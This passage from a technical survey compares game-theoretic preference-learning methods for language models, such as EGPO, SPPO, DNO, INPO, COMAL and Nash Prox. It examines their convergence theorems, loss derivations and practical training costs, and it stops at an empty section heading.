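Mirror-prox is a form of the *extragradient* method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976. In the three-reply game, the trial step leads to (0.178, 0.478, 0.343), as before. Updating the starting policy with the win rates measured there gives (0.184, 0.470, 0.346), and the KL divergence falls from 0.122 to 0.117. Each full update requires two rounds of sampling and two rounds of training. Liu and colleagues describe how to implement mirror-prox for language models but do not test it.

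Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use a trial step in the regularised game. The trial step is plain mirror descent for that game, and the real step repeats it from π_t with the win rates against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

With exact win rates and η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), each update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ. If each reply's measured win rate contains independent random error with variance parameter σ², the expected divergence still falls at this rate, down to a floor of 4σ² log(3n)/τ. With τ = 0.1 and three replies, lowering the floor to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per reply in each half-step.

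Zhou and colleagues approximate the original equilibrium by making the penalty's weight, τ, very small. To reach a duality gap of δ, they start from a uniform reference model and set τ = δ/(4 log n). No policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution exceeds log n, so no opponent can beat the regularised equilibrium by more than τ log n, or δ/4. The regularised equilibrium's duality gap is therefore at most δ/2, which leaves δ/2 for the remaining distance between it and the latest version. The latest version reaches a gap of at most δ after on the order of 1/(ηδ) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes exact win rates but doesn't require a full-support equilibrium.

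The paper's comparison of methods shortens this to 1/δ, omitting the step size. For a million replies and δ = 0.01, the largest allowed step is about one two-millionth, and the bound on the KL divergence takes about 11 billion updates to fall by a factor of e. The step limit is probably too strict, because EGPO simplifies a 2021 method by Cen and colleagues, and the rate Cai and colleagues quote for that method grows only with log n. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of small games, the trial step helped most at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tested. With stronger penalties, plain mirror descent did about as well.

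Cai and colleagues object that the developer has to choose τ in advance based on the target, so the guarantee applies only at the end of the run. They point out that running any no-regret rule and outputting the average policy in the final round meets the same standard and is much simpler. The objection is fair for small games, but a language model's average policy is a collection of networks, while EGPO's final version is a single policy.

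### Making the average the latest version

Cai and colleagues go on to turn any guarantee for the average policy into one for the latest version. Their reduction runs a no-regret rule in the background, producing internal policies π_1, π_2 and so on. In round t, the player uses the average π̄_t of the first t internal policies. The background rule needs the win rates against π_t, which nobody has played, but these can be recovered because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy:

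P(y ≻ π_t) = t P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

For example, in the three-reply game, c wins 64% of comparisons against the first policy and 63.89% against the average of the first two, so its win rate against the second policy is 2 × 0.6389 − 0.64 = 0.638. The background rule therefore makes the same choices as it would on its own, and the policy in play is always the running average of those choices. If the background rule is optimistic multiplicative weights, the exploitability is at most 2 log n / T in every round T, without any assumption about the equilibrium's support.

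This is the best guarantee of the group in theory, but it helps little with language models. The "latest version" is still a mixture of all the internal policies, so deploying it takes as many resources as deploying the average. Cai and colleagues list the need to compute a running average as a limitation. They are mainly interested in separate players who see only their own payoffs and can't coordinate, whereas a developer controls both players and can test any internal policy directly.

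### When players see only sampled outcomes

Convergence is much slower if each player draws one reply per round and sees only that reply's payoff. Cai and colleagues keep the policy nearly fixed during phase t, which lasts for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴, and estimate every reply's win rate in that time. A share 1/t of the draws is uniformly random, so that rare replies are also tested. Exploitability in phase t is about 1/t, and the first t phases contain about t⁵ rounds, so exploitability after T rounds is about T^(−1/5). Reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

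Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a rate of T^(−1/4) with phases of length t³ in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*. They warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable because their players observe the expected payoff of their mixed strategies, without the noise of sampling individual replies. For sampled outcomes, they cite a 2025 lower bound of T^(−1/3), which the best known method doesn't match.

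These limits apply to players who can't share information, but a developer sees both replies in each comparison and can ask the judge about any pair. In a small game, the developer could compare every pair many times and solve the resulting table, with an error that falls like 1/√T. A language model has too many possible replies for this. Uniform exploration is also pointless, because a uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish.

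### The methods compared

The table gives rates for exploitability after T updates, ignoring logarithmic factors in T. All the theorems treat the policy as a list of probabilities that each update can set exactly.

| Method | Game solved | Version covered | Rate | Main assumptions | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | 1/√T | Exact win rates | None |
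| COMAL | Original | Latest | None proved | Full-support equilibrium; accurate inner solutions | A run of inner updates for each reference model |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Original, through a series of regularised games | Latest | Linear in each regularised game; none proved overall | Every reply has positive probability at the start | A run of inner updates for each reference model |
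| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/T | Exact win rates | A second policy to train on the same comparisons |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Latest | Linear after an initial phase | Full-support equilibrium; exact win rates | Storing the previous win rates |
| EGPO, fixed penalty | Regularised | Latest | Linear, down to a noise floor | Step size of order 1/n | A second round of comparisons and training |
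| EGPO, tiny penalty | Original | Latest | n/T | Exact win rates; uniform start; accuracy chosen in advance | A second round of comparisons and training |
| Average-to-last reduction | Original | Latest, which is itself an average | (log n)/T | Exact win rates | Storing and running all internal policies |
| The same reduction with sampled outcomes | Original | Latest, which is itself an average | T^(−1/5) | Random exploration of every reply | Long phases of repeated play |

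Published comparisons give different convergence results for Magnetic Preference Optimization. Zhou and colleagues list it as reaching the original equilibrium only eventually, while Chen and colleagues report that it reaches a duality gap of δ after about 1/δ² updates.

### Is a full-support equilibrium plausible?

The assumption that Liu and colleagues call mild is almost certainly false for a language model, although it is weaker than the limit on log-probability ratios in INPO's analysis. A full-support equilibrium gives every possible reply some probability, and every reply ties with it, so it would lose to gibberish half the time. A single bad reply is enough to break the assumption. If the three-reply game gains a fourth reply that loses to each of the others 99% of the time, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11, 0), which gives the new reply no probability. Considering only replies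 that the starting model can produce hardly helps, because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some positive probability.

Equilibria rarely have full support, even when no reply is obviously bad. Suppose the margins between n replies are random and independent, and each is equally likely to favour either reply. A full-support equilibrium must solve the n equations that set every reply's score to one half. If n is even, these equations have no solution except by coincidence. If n is odd, they have one solution up to scale, and it is an equilibrium only if all its entries have the same sign. Reversing every comparison that involves one reply flips the sign of that reply's entry and leaves the others unchanged. All combinations of signs are therefore equally likely, and the probability that all the signs agree is 1/2^(n−1). This is 1/4 for three replies and about one in a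 thousand for eleven. Real replies also differ in quality, which makes full support even less likely.

COMAL can converge without it, however. Adding up the equation for KL(π* ‖ μ_{k+1}) over all the reference models gives

Σ [P(π* ≻ μ_{k+1}) − 1/2] ≤ τ KL(π* ‖ μ_1).

If the game has only one equilibrium, π* beats every reply it doesn't use by at least some margin m, a standard property of zero-sum games. The probabilities that the reference models give to unused replies then add up to at most τ KL(π* ‖ μ_1)/m over the whole run, so they shrink to zero. The probabilities of the replies that π* does use can't approach zero, because the KL divergence from π* never rises. The rest of Liu and colleagues' proof then applies to those replies alone, and the reference models converge to π*. Wei and colleagues' theorem also covers optimistic multiplicative weights when the equilibrium is unique, whether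 or not it uses every reply, but with the much worse constants.

The margin m can be tiny if the model can produce many near-duplicates. If a paraphrase loses to the original 50.1% of the time, m is 0.001. With τ = 0.1 and a starting KL divergence of 10, the bound would allow the paraphrase to hold nearly all the probability for about 1,000 reference models. This delay would do little harm, because a policy that always gives the paraphrase still wins 49.9% of comparisons with the original.

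## How is the update carried out on a language model?

The theorems assume that a developer can directly set the probability of every possible reply. With a language model, the developer can only sample replies, calculate the log-probability of any given reply, and change the model's parameters by gradient descent. The developer therefore has to express the update as a loss that training can reduce using a limited number of sampled replies.

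For multiplicative weights, the starting point is the logarithm of the update:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

For a sampled reply y, we can compute the log-ratio on the left from the new and old networks, and estimate the win rate by having the judge compare y with other samples. Z_t is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible reply.

Swamy and colleagues avoid this equation by treating the win rate as a reward and running a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) object that this requires fresh replies from the policy throughout training and a running estimate of the average reward. In self-play the reward changes too, so the developer has to coordinate changes in the policy, the estimate and the reward. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues and several other groups instead turned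 the equation into a regression problem.

### Replacing the normaliser with a constant

SPPO, from Wu and colleagues, substitutes η/2 for log Z_t and fits each reply's log-ratio separately. Over replies drawn from π_t, it minimises the average of

( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] )²,

where P̂ is the win rate estimated from samples. Replies that win more than half the time gain probability, and replies that win less than half the time lose it.

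The constant η/2 is a good approximation to log Z_t when η is small, because log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. At η = 0.3 the error is at most about 0.011. In the first step of the three-reply game with η = 1, the targets correspond to probabilities that sum to 1.005, which is close enough to 1. But with η = 20, log Z_1 is 11.6 instead of 10, and the target for reply c would raise its probability from 0.3 to 4.9.

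Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments. At that size the upper bound is useless, and the accuracy of the constant η/2 depends on the judge. They work out two extreme cases with many replies. In the first, a coin flip fixes the winner of each pair, so every reply beats about half of the others and log Z_t approaches η/2. In the second, the replies have a strict ranking, so their win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1)/η). At η = 1 this is 0.54, close to the constant's 0.5, but at η = 1,000 it is 993, almost twice the constant's 500. They chose η/2 because irregular preferences were part of their motivation, and they suggest tuning the constant.

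The choice matters less than one would expect from these numbers, at least early in a round. When π still equals π_t, the gradient of the SPPO loss is −2η times the average of [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] ∇log π(y). This is the *policy gradient*, the basic update of reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward. Subtracting a constant other than 1/2 would leave the average unchanged, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over replies drawn from π. This constant, called a *baseline*, affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

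This argument weakens as π moves away from π_t, and it fails if the developer trains on selected replies. Wu and colleagues, for example, keep only the best and worst of five replies. Using η/2 as the constant, the loss raises the probability of the best reply and lowers that of the worst, whereas a constant of 993 would lower the probability of even a reply that beat the other four.

The targets are also unreachable at η = 1,000. A reply that beats the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9, so its target probability is e^400 times its current one. Training stops long before the model reaches that target, so the length of training and the learning rate limit the size of the update more than η does.

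### Subtracting two replies

Another way to deal with log Z_t is to write the equation for two replies to the same prompt and subtract, as DPO does:

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π_{t+1}(y′)/π_t(y′)] = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

REBEL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, minimises the squared difference between the two sides. DNO, the method of Rosset and colleagues, first converts both sides into probabilities. Let Δ be the left side with the policy in training, π, in place of π_{t+1}. DNO sets

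ẑ = σ(Δ/η) and z = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)),

and minimises the cross-entropy −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ), which is smallest when ẑ = z. For replies c and a in the first round of the three-reply game, the win rates are 0.64 and 0.39, so the target z is σ(0.25), or 0.56.

Since the equation holds for every pair of replies, the two replies can come from an older version or a different model, provided that the win rates are still measured against π_t. Their source affects only how much data an accurate fit requires.

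Wu and colleagues criticise pairwise losses because they control only the gap between two replies. The winner's probability may fall as long as the loser's falls further, a problem that other researchers had observed with DPO. The difference from SPPO is easy to see for a single comparison. Let u_w and u_l be the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. The SPPO loss is then

(u_w − η/2)² + (u_l + η/2)² = ½(u_w − u_l − η)² + ½(u_w + u_l)².

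The first term on the right is a pairwise loss. The second keeps the two log-ratios balanced around zero, which makes training less likely to lower both. With enough data this term would be unnecessary, because the gaps between all replies completely determine the policy. The criticism is stronger when each prompt supplies only one pair.

### Why a single verdict can replace the win rate

REBEL and DNO need each reply's win rate against the whole policy, which takes many comparisons to estimate. INPO, from Zhang and colleagues, needs one verdict per pair. It works in the regularised game, where the mirror descent update also contains the reference model. Taking logarithms and subtracting two replies suggests the quantity

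h(π) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − ητ log[μ(y)/μ(y′)] − (1 − ητ) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)],

which for the correct next policy equals η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)]. The average squared difference between these two quantities would make a suitable loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that π_{t+1} is its only minimiser among policies that can produce the same replies as μ.

They then remove the win rates. Draw y and y′ independently from π_t, ask the judge once which is better, and minimise the average of

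( h(π) − η/2 )²,

with the winner in the place of y and the loser in the place of y′. Why does this give the same policy? Suppose that y beats y′ with probability p. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of h, so the average loss over the judge's possible verdicts is

p(h − η/2)² + (1 − p)(h + η/2)² = h² − 2ηh(p − 1/2) + η²/4.

The loss with exact win rates has P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) in place of p − 1/2, and a different last term that doesn't depend on π. So the two losses have the same minimiser if multiplying h by either quantity gives the same average.

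To check this, we can write h as k(y) − k(y′), where k contains the terms that depend on a single reply. With y fixed, the average of p − 1/2 over random opponents y′ is P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2. With y′ fixed, the average over y is −[P(y′ ≻ π_t) − 1/2]. Both averages therefore equal twice the average of k(y)[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2].

Individual pairs can push the policy in the wrong direction. In the three-reply game, c has a higher win rate than a against the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), yet it loses to a 80% of the time. Pairs of c and a therefore push c down relative to a. But c is also paired with b, which is more common than a and usually loses to c. With τ = 0, the best fit to all the pairs puts c above a by 0.25η and above b by 0.18η, which is exactly η times the differences in their win rates.

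The derivation requires the developer to draw both replies at random and keep every pair. Keeping only the best and worst of several samples violates this condition. Suppose two replies are equally likely under π_t, and one beats the other 60% of the time. The correct gap is 0.1η, and the targets from single random verdicts average to exactly that. If the judge's ranking always puts the stronger reply first, every pair has a target of η/2, which is five times too large. A judge that always names the likelier winner would also change the game, moving the equilibrium in the three-reply example from (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

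### New replies after every gradient step

SPPO, DNO and INPO collect a large batch of replies, train on it, and only then update the opponent. *Online IPO*, which Calandriello and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws new replies from the policy after every gradient step. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the loss is the average of

( log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[μ(y_w)/μ(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )².

This is INPO's loss with η = 1/τ, the value at which h does not depend on π_t. The gradient is computed with the sampled replies held fixed, even though changing π would also change which replies are sampled.

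Averaging over pairs and verdicts as before shows that the gradient of this loss is

−(4/τ) × average of [P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))] ∇log π(y).

The average is the policy gradient of the regularised game for a player whose opponent is a frozen copy of itself. So each descent step on the online IPO loss is an ascent step in self-play, up to a scale factor. The gradient is zero at the regularised equilibrium, where the bracketed term has the same value for every reply.

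The equivalence depends on continually drawing new replies. Training to the minimum on replies from one fixed policy would instead produce the regularised best response to that policy. If that policy is the reference model, the result is a single multiplicative weights step with η = 1/τ, which overshoots in the three-reply game when τ is 0.1.

The equivalence also does not transfer the convergence theorems for mirror descent. In a policy with a separate adjustable log-weight for each reply, a policy gradient step changes each log-weight in proportion to the reply's current probability, so the log-weight of an excellent reply that the model gives once in a million tries hardly changes. Multiplicative weights would raise it as much as that of a common reply with the same win rate. Zhang and colleagues considered it unclear how to minimise the online IPO loss effectively, and designed INPO to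 work in rounds.

Munos and colleagues also train Nash-MD by policy gradient. They draw y from the policy and y′ from the token-by-token blend of the policy and the reference model, then multiply ∇log π(y) by

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The 1/2 is a baseline. IPO-MD, a related method from Calandriello and colleagues, draws both replies from the blend and applies the online IPO loss to them.

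### One operation behind the losses

Liu and colleagues point out that PPO, DPO, IPO, SPPO, REBEL and INPO can all carry out the same operation, known as the *prox step*. It takes a starting policy π and a number g(y) for each reply, and returns

Prox(π, g)(y) ∝ π(y) exp(g(y)).

The updates discussed so far differ in the policy they start from and in how they set g:

| Update | Starting policy | g(y) |
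|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Reference model μ | r(y)/τ |
| SPPO, REBEL, DNO | Latest version π_t | η P(y ≻ π_t) |
| INPO | Latest version π_t | η [P(y ≻ π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y))] |
| Nash-MD | Blend ν_t | η P(y ≻ ν_t) |
| Real step of mirror-prox | Latest version π_t | η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2}) |

This separates the choice of game-solving rule from the choice of training loss. For example, the IPO loss in Liu and colleagues' version measures log-ratios relative to one policy while the replies come from another, as the real step of mirror-prox requires. COMAL needs even less new code, because INPO can solve each of its regularised games.

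The losses lead to the same policy only if the network can represent the minimizing policy and training reaches it. With few samples or short training, they can produce different models, as the dispute over pairwise losses suggests.

### One round of training

A typical round goes as follows, with figures from Wu and colleagues' experiments with SPPO:

1. Take a new set of prompts. They split about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, into three parts and used one part per round to limit overfitting.
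2. Draw K replies to each prompt from the current policy. They used K = 5.
3. Have the judge compare the replies with one another, and average the results to estimate each reply's win rate.
4. Choose the replies to train on. They kept the best and the worst of each five.
5. Train a copy of the policy on the chosen loss. The frozen original supplies the log-probabilities under π_t, which the developer can calculate in advance.
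6. Replace the old policy with the new one, which now generates the replies and serves as the opponent.

Comparing every pair of K replies takes K(K − 1)/2 judge calls per prompt. With five replies, this means 10 calls per prompt, or 200,000 for a round of 20,000 prompts. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the first position, doubles the number of calls. This was practical for Wu and colleagues because their judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. Estimating log Z_t instead of using the constant would require B extra replies per prompt and another K × B calls.

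The original version of INPO needs only two replies and one call per prompt, or 20,000 calls for the same round. In practice, developers often use more of both. For example, Liu and colleagues ran INPO and COMAL with Zhang and colleagues' setup of drawing five replies per prompt, comparing all pairs, and training on the best and worst.

The average in SPPO's estimate includes each reply's comparison with itself, which counts as one half. This shrinks every estimated margin by a fifth with five replies and by half with two, so the update acts as if the step size η were smaller.

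Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each round of 10,000 prompts took about five hours on eight GPUs. Their longest runs had 42 rounds, or roughly 210 hours of training. These runs are unusually long, but the simulations and convergence bounds often involve hundreds or thousands of updates.

### What the practical version of DNO changes

Rosset and colleagues didn't train their models with the cross-entropy loss above, because they couldn't obtain exact win rates. Their practical version makes several substitutions:

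- **Teacher replies.** A reply from GPT-4 Turbo joins the five drawn from the policy.
- **Ratings.** GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, scoring all six replies in one query on a six-point scale.
- **A margin.** A winner must score at least 5, and a loser must score at least 2 points less. If the winner came from the policy, 1 point is enough.
- **Old pairs.** Each round reuses up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, 15% of those from the round before, and so on, so that the model doesn't return to earlier bad habits.
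- **The DPO loss**, with π_t as the reference model.
- **Model selection.** The developer keeps the version that does best on validation data instead of the average policy.

The margin is meant to justify using the DPO loss. DNO's cross-entropy becomes the DPO loss when the target z is 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 and z is at most σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues get around this limit by multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same constant c, which leaves the ideal next policy unchanged. If the two win rates differ by 0.5, c = 6 raises z to σ(3), about 0.95. A wider margin allows a smaller c, which tightens their error bound.

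The numbers used in practice don't fit this argument well. After the rescaling, the coefficient on DPO's log-ratios is c/η. Rosset and colleagues set it to 0.1 or 0.05, so with c = 6 the step size η would be at least 60. Multiplicative weights already overshoots badly in the three-reply game at η = 20. If z is exactly 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so it has no minimum to define the next policy, and the size of the step depends on when training stops.

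Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt this version from its published description and concluded that it doesn't inherit DNO's guarantees. They say it departs from the theory by using finite samples, ratings, a margin and reused pairs, and by choosing a single version. They also note that a large gap on a six-point scale needn't mean a large gap in win rates. In their tests, raising the margin from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs left from 148,764 to 1,815.

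Two of the changes also alter the game. Adding a teacher's reply makes the policy's samples compete partly against another model. The average-policy proof relies on the learner tying with its opponent in every round, which no longer holds. The ratings give each reply a single score within a query, so the preferences from one query cannot form a cycle. Rosset and colleagues defend the ratings as a best effort at general preferences, since the judge sees the replies side by side and a reply's score can depend on the other replies. Cycles could therefore still appear across queries, but the procedure discards most of the information that distinguishes a preference function from a reward.

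Rosset and colleagues offer a different reassurance, that every exact update beats the version before it. Staying put would score one half on the objective that each mirror descent step maximises, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

A policy can beat its predecessor without being closer to the equilibrium. In the three-reply game, the first step with η = 1 produces a policy that beats its predecessor 50.9% of the time but is further from π* in KL divergence. Some researchers suggest that carefully designed repeated DPO could approach the equilibrium of any preference function. However, no theorem supports this for the practical version, and the plain repeated DPO that Liu and colleagues simulated jumped between extremes.

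The practical version needs much less judging. For 63,967 prompts, Tsai and colleagues made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, roughly half to write the teacher's replies and half to rate the candidates. Comparing every pair of six replies per prompt would have taken about 960,000 calls. Three rounds with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. In each round, training took six to eight hours, generating replies took three to four, and rating them took about two.

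## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks trained on samples?

Most of the convergence theorems assume many small, exact updates, but developers make a few large, approximate ones. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies, but training may still work. For most of these assumptions, nobody has proved that training fails without them. The exception is coverage, because a standard method provably gets stuck if the model almost never samples a good reply.

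### The number of rounds

After T exact rounds of multiplicative weights with the best step size, a reply y beats the average policy with probability at most 1/2 + √(log(1/π_1(y))/(2T)). Suppose the starting model gives a good 200-token reply a log-probability of −200, or −1 per token on average. The square root then has these values:

| Rounds | Bound on the reply's win rate minus one half |
|---|---|
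| 3 | 5.8 |
| 42 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 0.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 |

A win rate can exceed one half by at most 0.5, so the bound rules out nothing for the first 400 rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds, and the longest runs by Liu and colleagues lasted 42. At the five hours per round that those runs took, 40,000 rounds would take 23 years.

The bound is more useful against opponents that resemble the starting model. An opponent with a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model could win at most 61% of the time after 42 exact rounds, and at most 91% after three.

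These are worst-case figures. Suppose the good reply beats every other reply 90% of the time and the others all tie. An exact update then raises the good reply's log-odds by about 0.4η. With η = 0.2, the step size behind the 40,000-round figure, the policy would favour the good reply after about 2,500 rounds. With η = 500, a single update would be enough. So if the best replies don't form a cycle, larger steps can make up for a small number of rounds.

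### The step size

Published experiments use very large steps. Liu and colleagues began their COMAL run with a step size of η = 500 and kept ητ at 1/3, so τ was 1/1500. For this τ, their own theorem for the inner solver requires η to be at most 0.00133, and they used 375,000 times that. They later lowered η to 100, which is still 15,000 times the corresponding limit. Obeying the theorem would have been impractical, because at the largest allowed step its bound takes about 1.6 million updates to halve, or roughly 890 years at five hours per update.

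Exact updates of this size would work very badly in a cyclic game. In the three-reply game with η = 500, ητ = 1/3 and the usual starting policy, the policy would answer c almost every time after the first update, a after the second and third, and b after the fourth. Each of these policies loses at least 80% of comparisons to some other reply. The language model in the COMAL experiment, by contrast, improved for about thirty rounds. Preferences among replies to its prompts may have had few cycles, but its actual steps were also much smaller than exact updates with the same η.

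As with SPPO at η = 1,000, training stops long before the policy reaches its target. With η = 500, the target under the INPO loss is a shift of roughly 250 in the log-odds between winner and loser. Each round consisted of three passes over about 10,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 1,000 gradient steps, with a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the log-odds for a pair shift by only 10 during a round, that pair has reached the target for η = 20.

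The size of the real step is therefore unknown. Liu and colleagues mainly report win rates and reply lengths, and the size can't be worked out from either. To estimate it, a developer would have to compare changes in log-probability on fresh replies with differences in those replies' win rates.

The nominal η still matters. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO for three rounds at four step sizes. As η rose from 133 to 1,067, the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 53.7% to 30.2%, below the untrained model's 34.8%. They also lowered τ as they raised η, so the step size may not be the only cause. The result suggests that developers can't rely on short training to make a large η safe.

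### What the network can represent

A network can represent only some of the policies that the theorems allow, because the same parameters determine its replies to every prompt.

For example, a model might have one parameter, which sets how often it gives a short reply to either of two prompts. The judge prefers the short reply 90% of the time for the first prompt and the long reply 80% of the time for the second. The equilibrium would be to give the short reply to the first and the long reply to the second, which this model can't do. Its best strategy is to always give the short reply, and no model of the same kind beats that strategy. An opponent that can treat the prompts differently wins against it 65% of the time.

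A limited network may not have an equilibrium among the policies it can represent. If preferences among answers a, b and c form a cycle, and the network can only give the same answer every time, each of its policies loses to another. The minimax theorem's guarantee of an equilibrium relies on players being able to mix their options freely, but a mixture of two networks' policies is generally not a policy that a single such network can represent.

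Theorists rule out such cases by assuming *realisability*. In Nan and colleagues' version, the set of available policies must contain the equilibrium and the exact update of every policy in the set that is not already very close to the equilibrium. Nobody has shown that a language model satisfies this assumption.

Approximate updates would be enough if their errors were small or cancelled out. Let e_t(y) be the amount by which round t leaves the log-probability of y below its exact target. Repeating the proof for the average policy with this error adds one term to the bound on y's advantage:

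(1/(ηT)) Σ e_t(y).

At η = 0.2, an average shortfall of 0.01 per round adds 0.05 to the guaranteed bound after 40,000 rounds, doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10. For a 200-token reply, that shortfall is an error of about 0.005% in each token's probability. Random errors would largely cancel over many rounds, but a consistent error, such as a network's difficulty in raising the probability of one kind of reply, would not.

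### Gradient descent on the weights

The win rate against a fixed opponent is linear in the reply probabilities but not concave in the network's weights. Gradient descent can therefore stall far from the best policy, even if the network can represent that policy.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for self-play policy gradient, which online IPO performs. It measures progress by *regularised exploitability*, E, the best score any opponent can reach in the regularised game, minus one half.

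Their analysis replaces convexity with weaker conditions, the most important of which involve two numbers:

- G limits how fast the policy can change. If the weights move a distance d, the reply probabilities change by at most Gd in total.
- m rules out flat regions far from equilibrium. The squared length of the gradient must be at least 2mE, up to a small error.

The latest version provably converges to the regularised equilibrium if τm ≥ G². With exact gradients, E then shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

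The condition on τ comes from what Tiapkin and colleagues call the moving best response. A gradient step with learning rate γ and gradient g improves the policy's score against a frozen copy of itself by about γ‖g‖². But then the opponent becomes the new policy, and the best response to it changes too. This can undo up to

γ G ‖g‖ √(E/(2τ))

of the improvement. Since E is at most ‖g‖²/(2m), the loss is at most γ‖g‖² · G/(2√(τm)). The improvement is larger whenever 4τm > G², and the theorem's condition is a stricter version of this. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it reduces the improvement and the loss by the same factor.

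The condition is very hard to meet. For a policy with a separate adjustable weight for each reply, their constants give G = 1, and τm is below 1 for every τ up to 1. With three equally likely replies and their formula for m, the condition requires τ to be about 13, whereas Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008. At τ = 13, the penalty would let training change the relative probability of two replies by at most 8%.

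Sampling noise causes a second difficulty. When the objective is fixed, a falling learning rate eventually averages out the noise in the gradients. In self-play, the noise also moves the opponent, and its effect on the bound doesn't fade as the learning rate falls. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore increase the batch size in proportion to the number of steps taken. For a single prompt, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons and 1/ε updates. For many prompts, under different conditions on the network, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons and 1/ε² updates. These rates leave out constants that depend on the reference model. In the single-prompt case, the constant m contains roughly the fourth power of the smallest reference probability. If the rarest reply has a log-probability of −200, that fourth power is e^(−800).

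None of this proves that online IPO fails with a weak penalty. Liu and colleagues' theorem covers every positive τ if the updates are exact, are made in the space of policies, and use small enough steps. Tiapkin and colleagues say they don't know whether, for networks, their condition reflects a real instability or a limit of the proof.

### Adding a second reference model

Their remedy is the *proximal point method*, which adds a second penalty, τ′ KL(π ‖ π_k), for moving away from a recent version of the policy, π_k. The algorithm solves this more strongly regularised game by self-play, uses the solution as the next π_k, and repeats. Unlike COMAL, it keeps μ fixed throughout and aims for the equilibrium regularised toward μ.

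Each inner game has a total penalty weight of τ + τ′, so a large enough τ′ satisfies the condition even if τ is small, but a larger τ′ slows progress. With exact inner solutions, each outer round divides the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + τ/τ′. The theorem covers every τ up to 1, but in the proof for separately adjustable replies, the required τ′ grows roughly like e^(3/τ) as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.01 that is e^300, so the theorem guarantees eventual convergence but not convergence in a realistic time.

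The practical version, *Nash Prox*, is a small change to online IPO. Write π̂ for the second reference model and P̂ for the judge's estimate. For each reply, define

u(y) = [τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ′ log(π(y)/π̂(y))] / (τ + τ′).

The loss is the average of

( u(y) − u(y′) − [P̂(y ≻ y′) − 1/2]/(τ + τ′) )².

After each gradient step, the parameters of π̂ move a fraction κ of the way toward those of the current policy, so about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one outer round. Tiapkin and colleagues shrink κ during training and set τ′ = 10τ in their experiments. With τ = 0.01, the total weight is 0.11, which is far too low to meet their condition according to the constants above. The theorem motivates Nash Prox, but its guarantee doesn't apply to the algorithm.

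They tested it on a simulated game with 100 replies. Each prompt is a random 2 × 2 matrix that determines all the preferences between the replies, and no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce them. A small network reads the matrix and outputs a probability for each reply. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached a lower regularised exploitability than online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, while online DPO diverged. The exploitability of every other method rose and fell during training. EGPO's trial step, which has a convergence proof for exact win rates, wasn't enough to stabilise the network. (Nash Prox also beat online IPO on a language model with 4 billion parameters.)

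Tiapkin and colleagues go too far in treating this uneven progress as direct evidence that their condition on τ is necessary, because exploitability can rise even while a policy approaches the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, policies at the same small distance from equilibrium can differ in exploitability by a factor of two, depending on their direction from it. The exploitability of a policy that spirals slowly inward would therefore rise and fall three times per lap. In their own rock-paper-scissors experiment, exploitability was uneven for every method, including Nash Prox. The simulations support using a second reference model, but they don't show that online IPO can't converge without one.

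### Replies the model never samples

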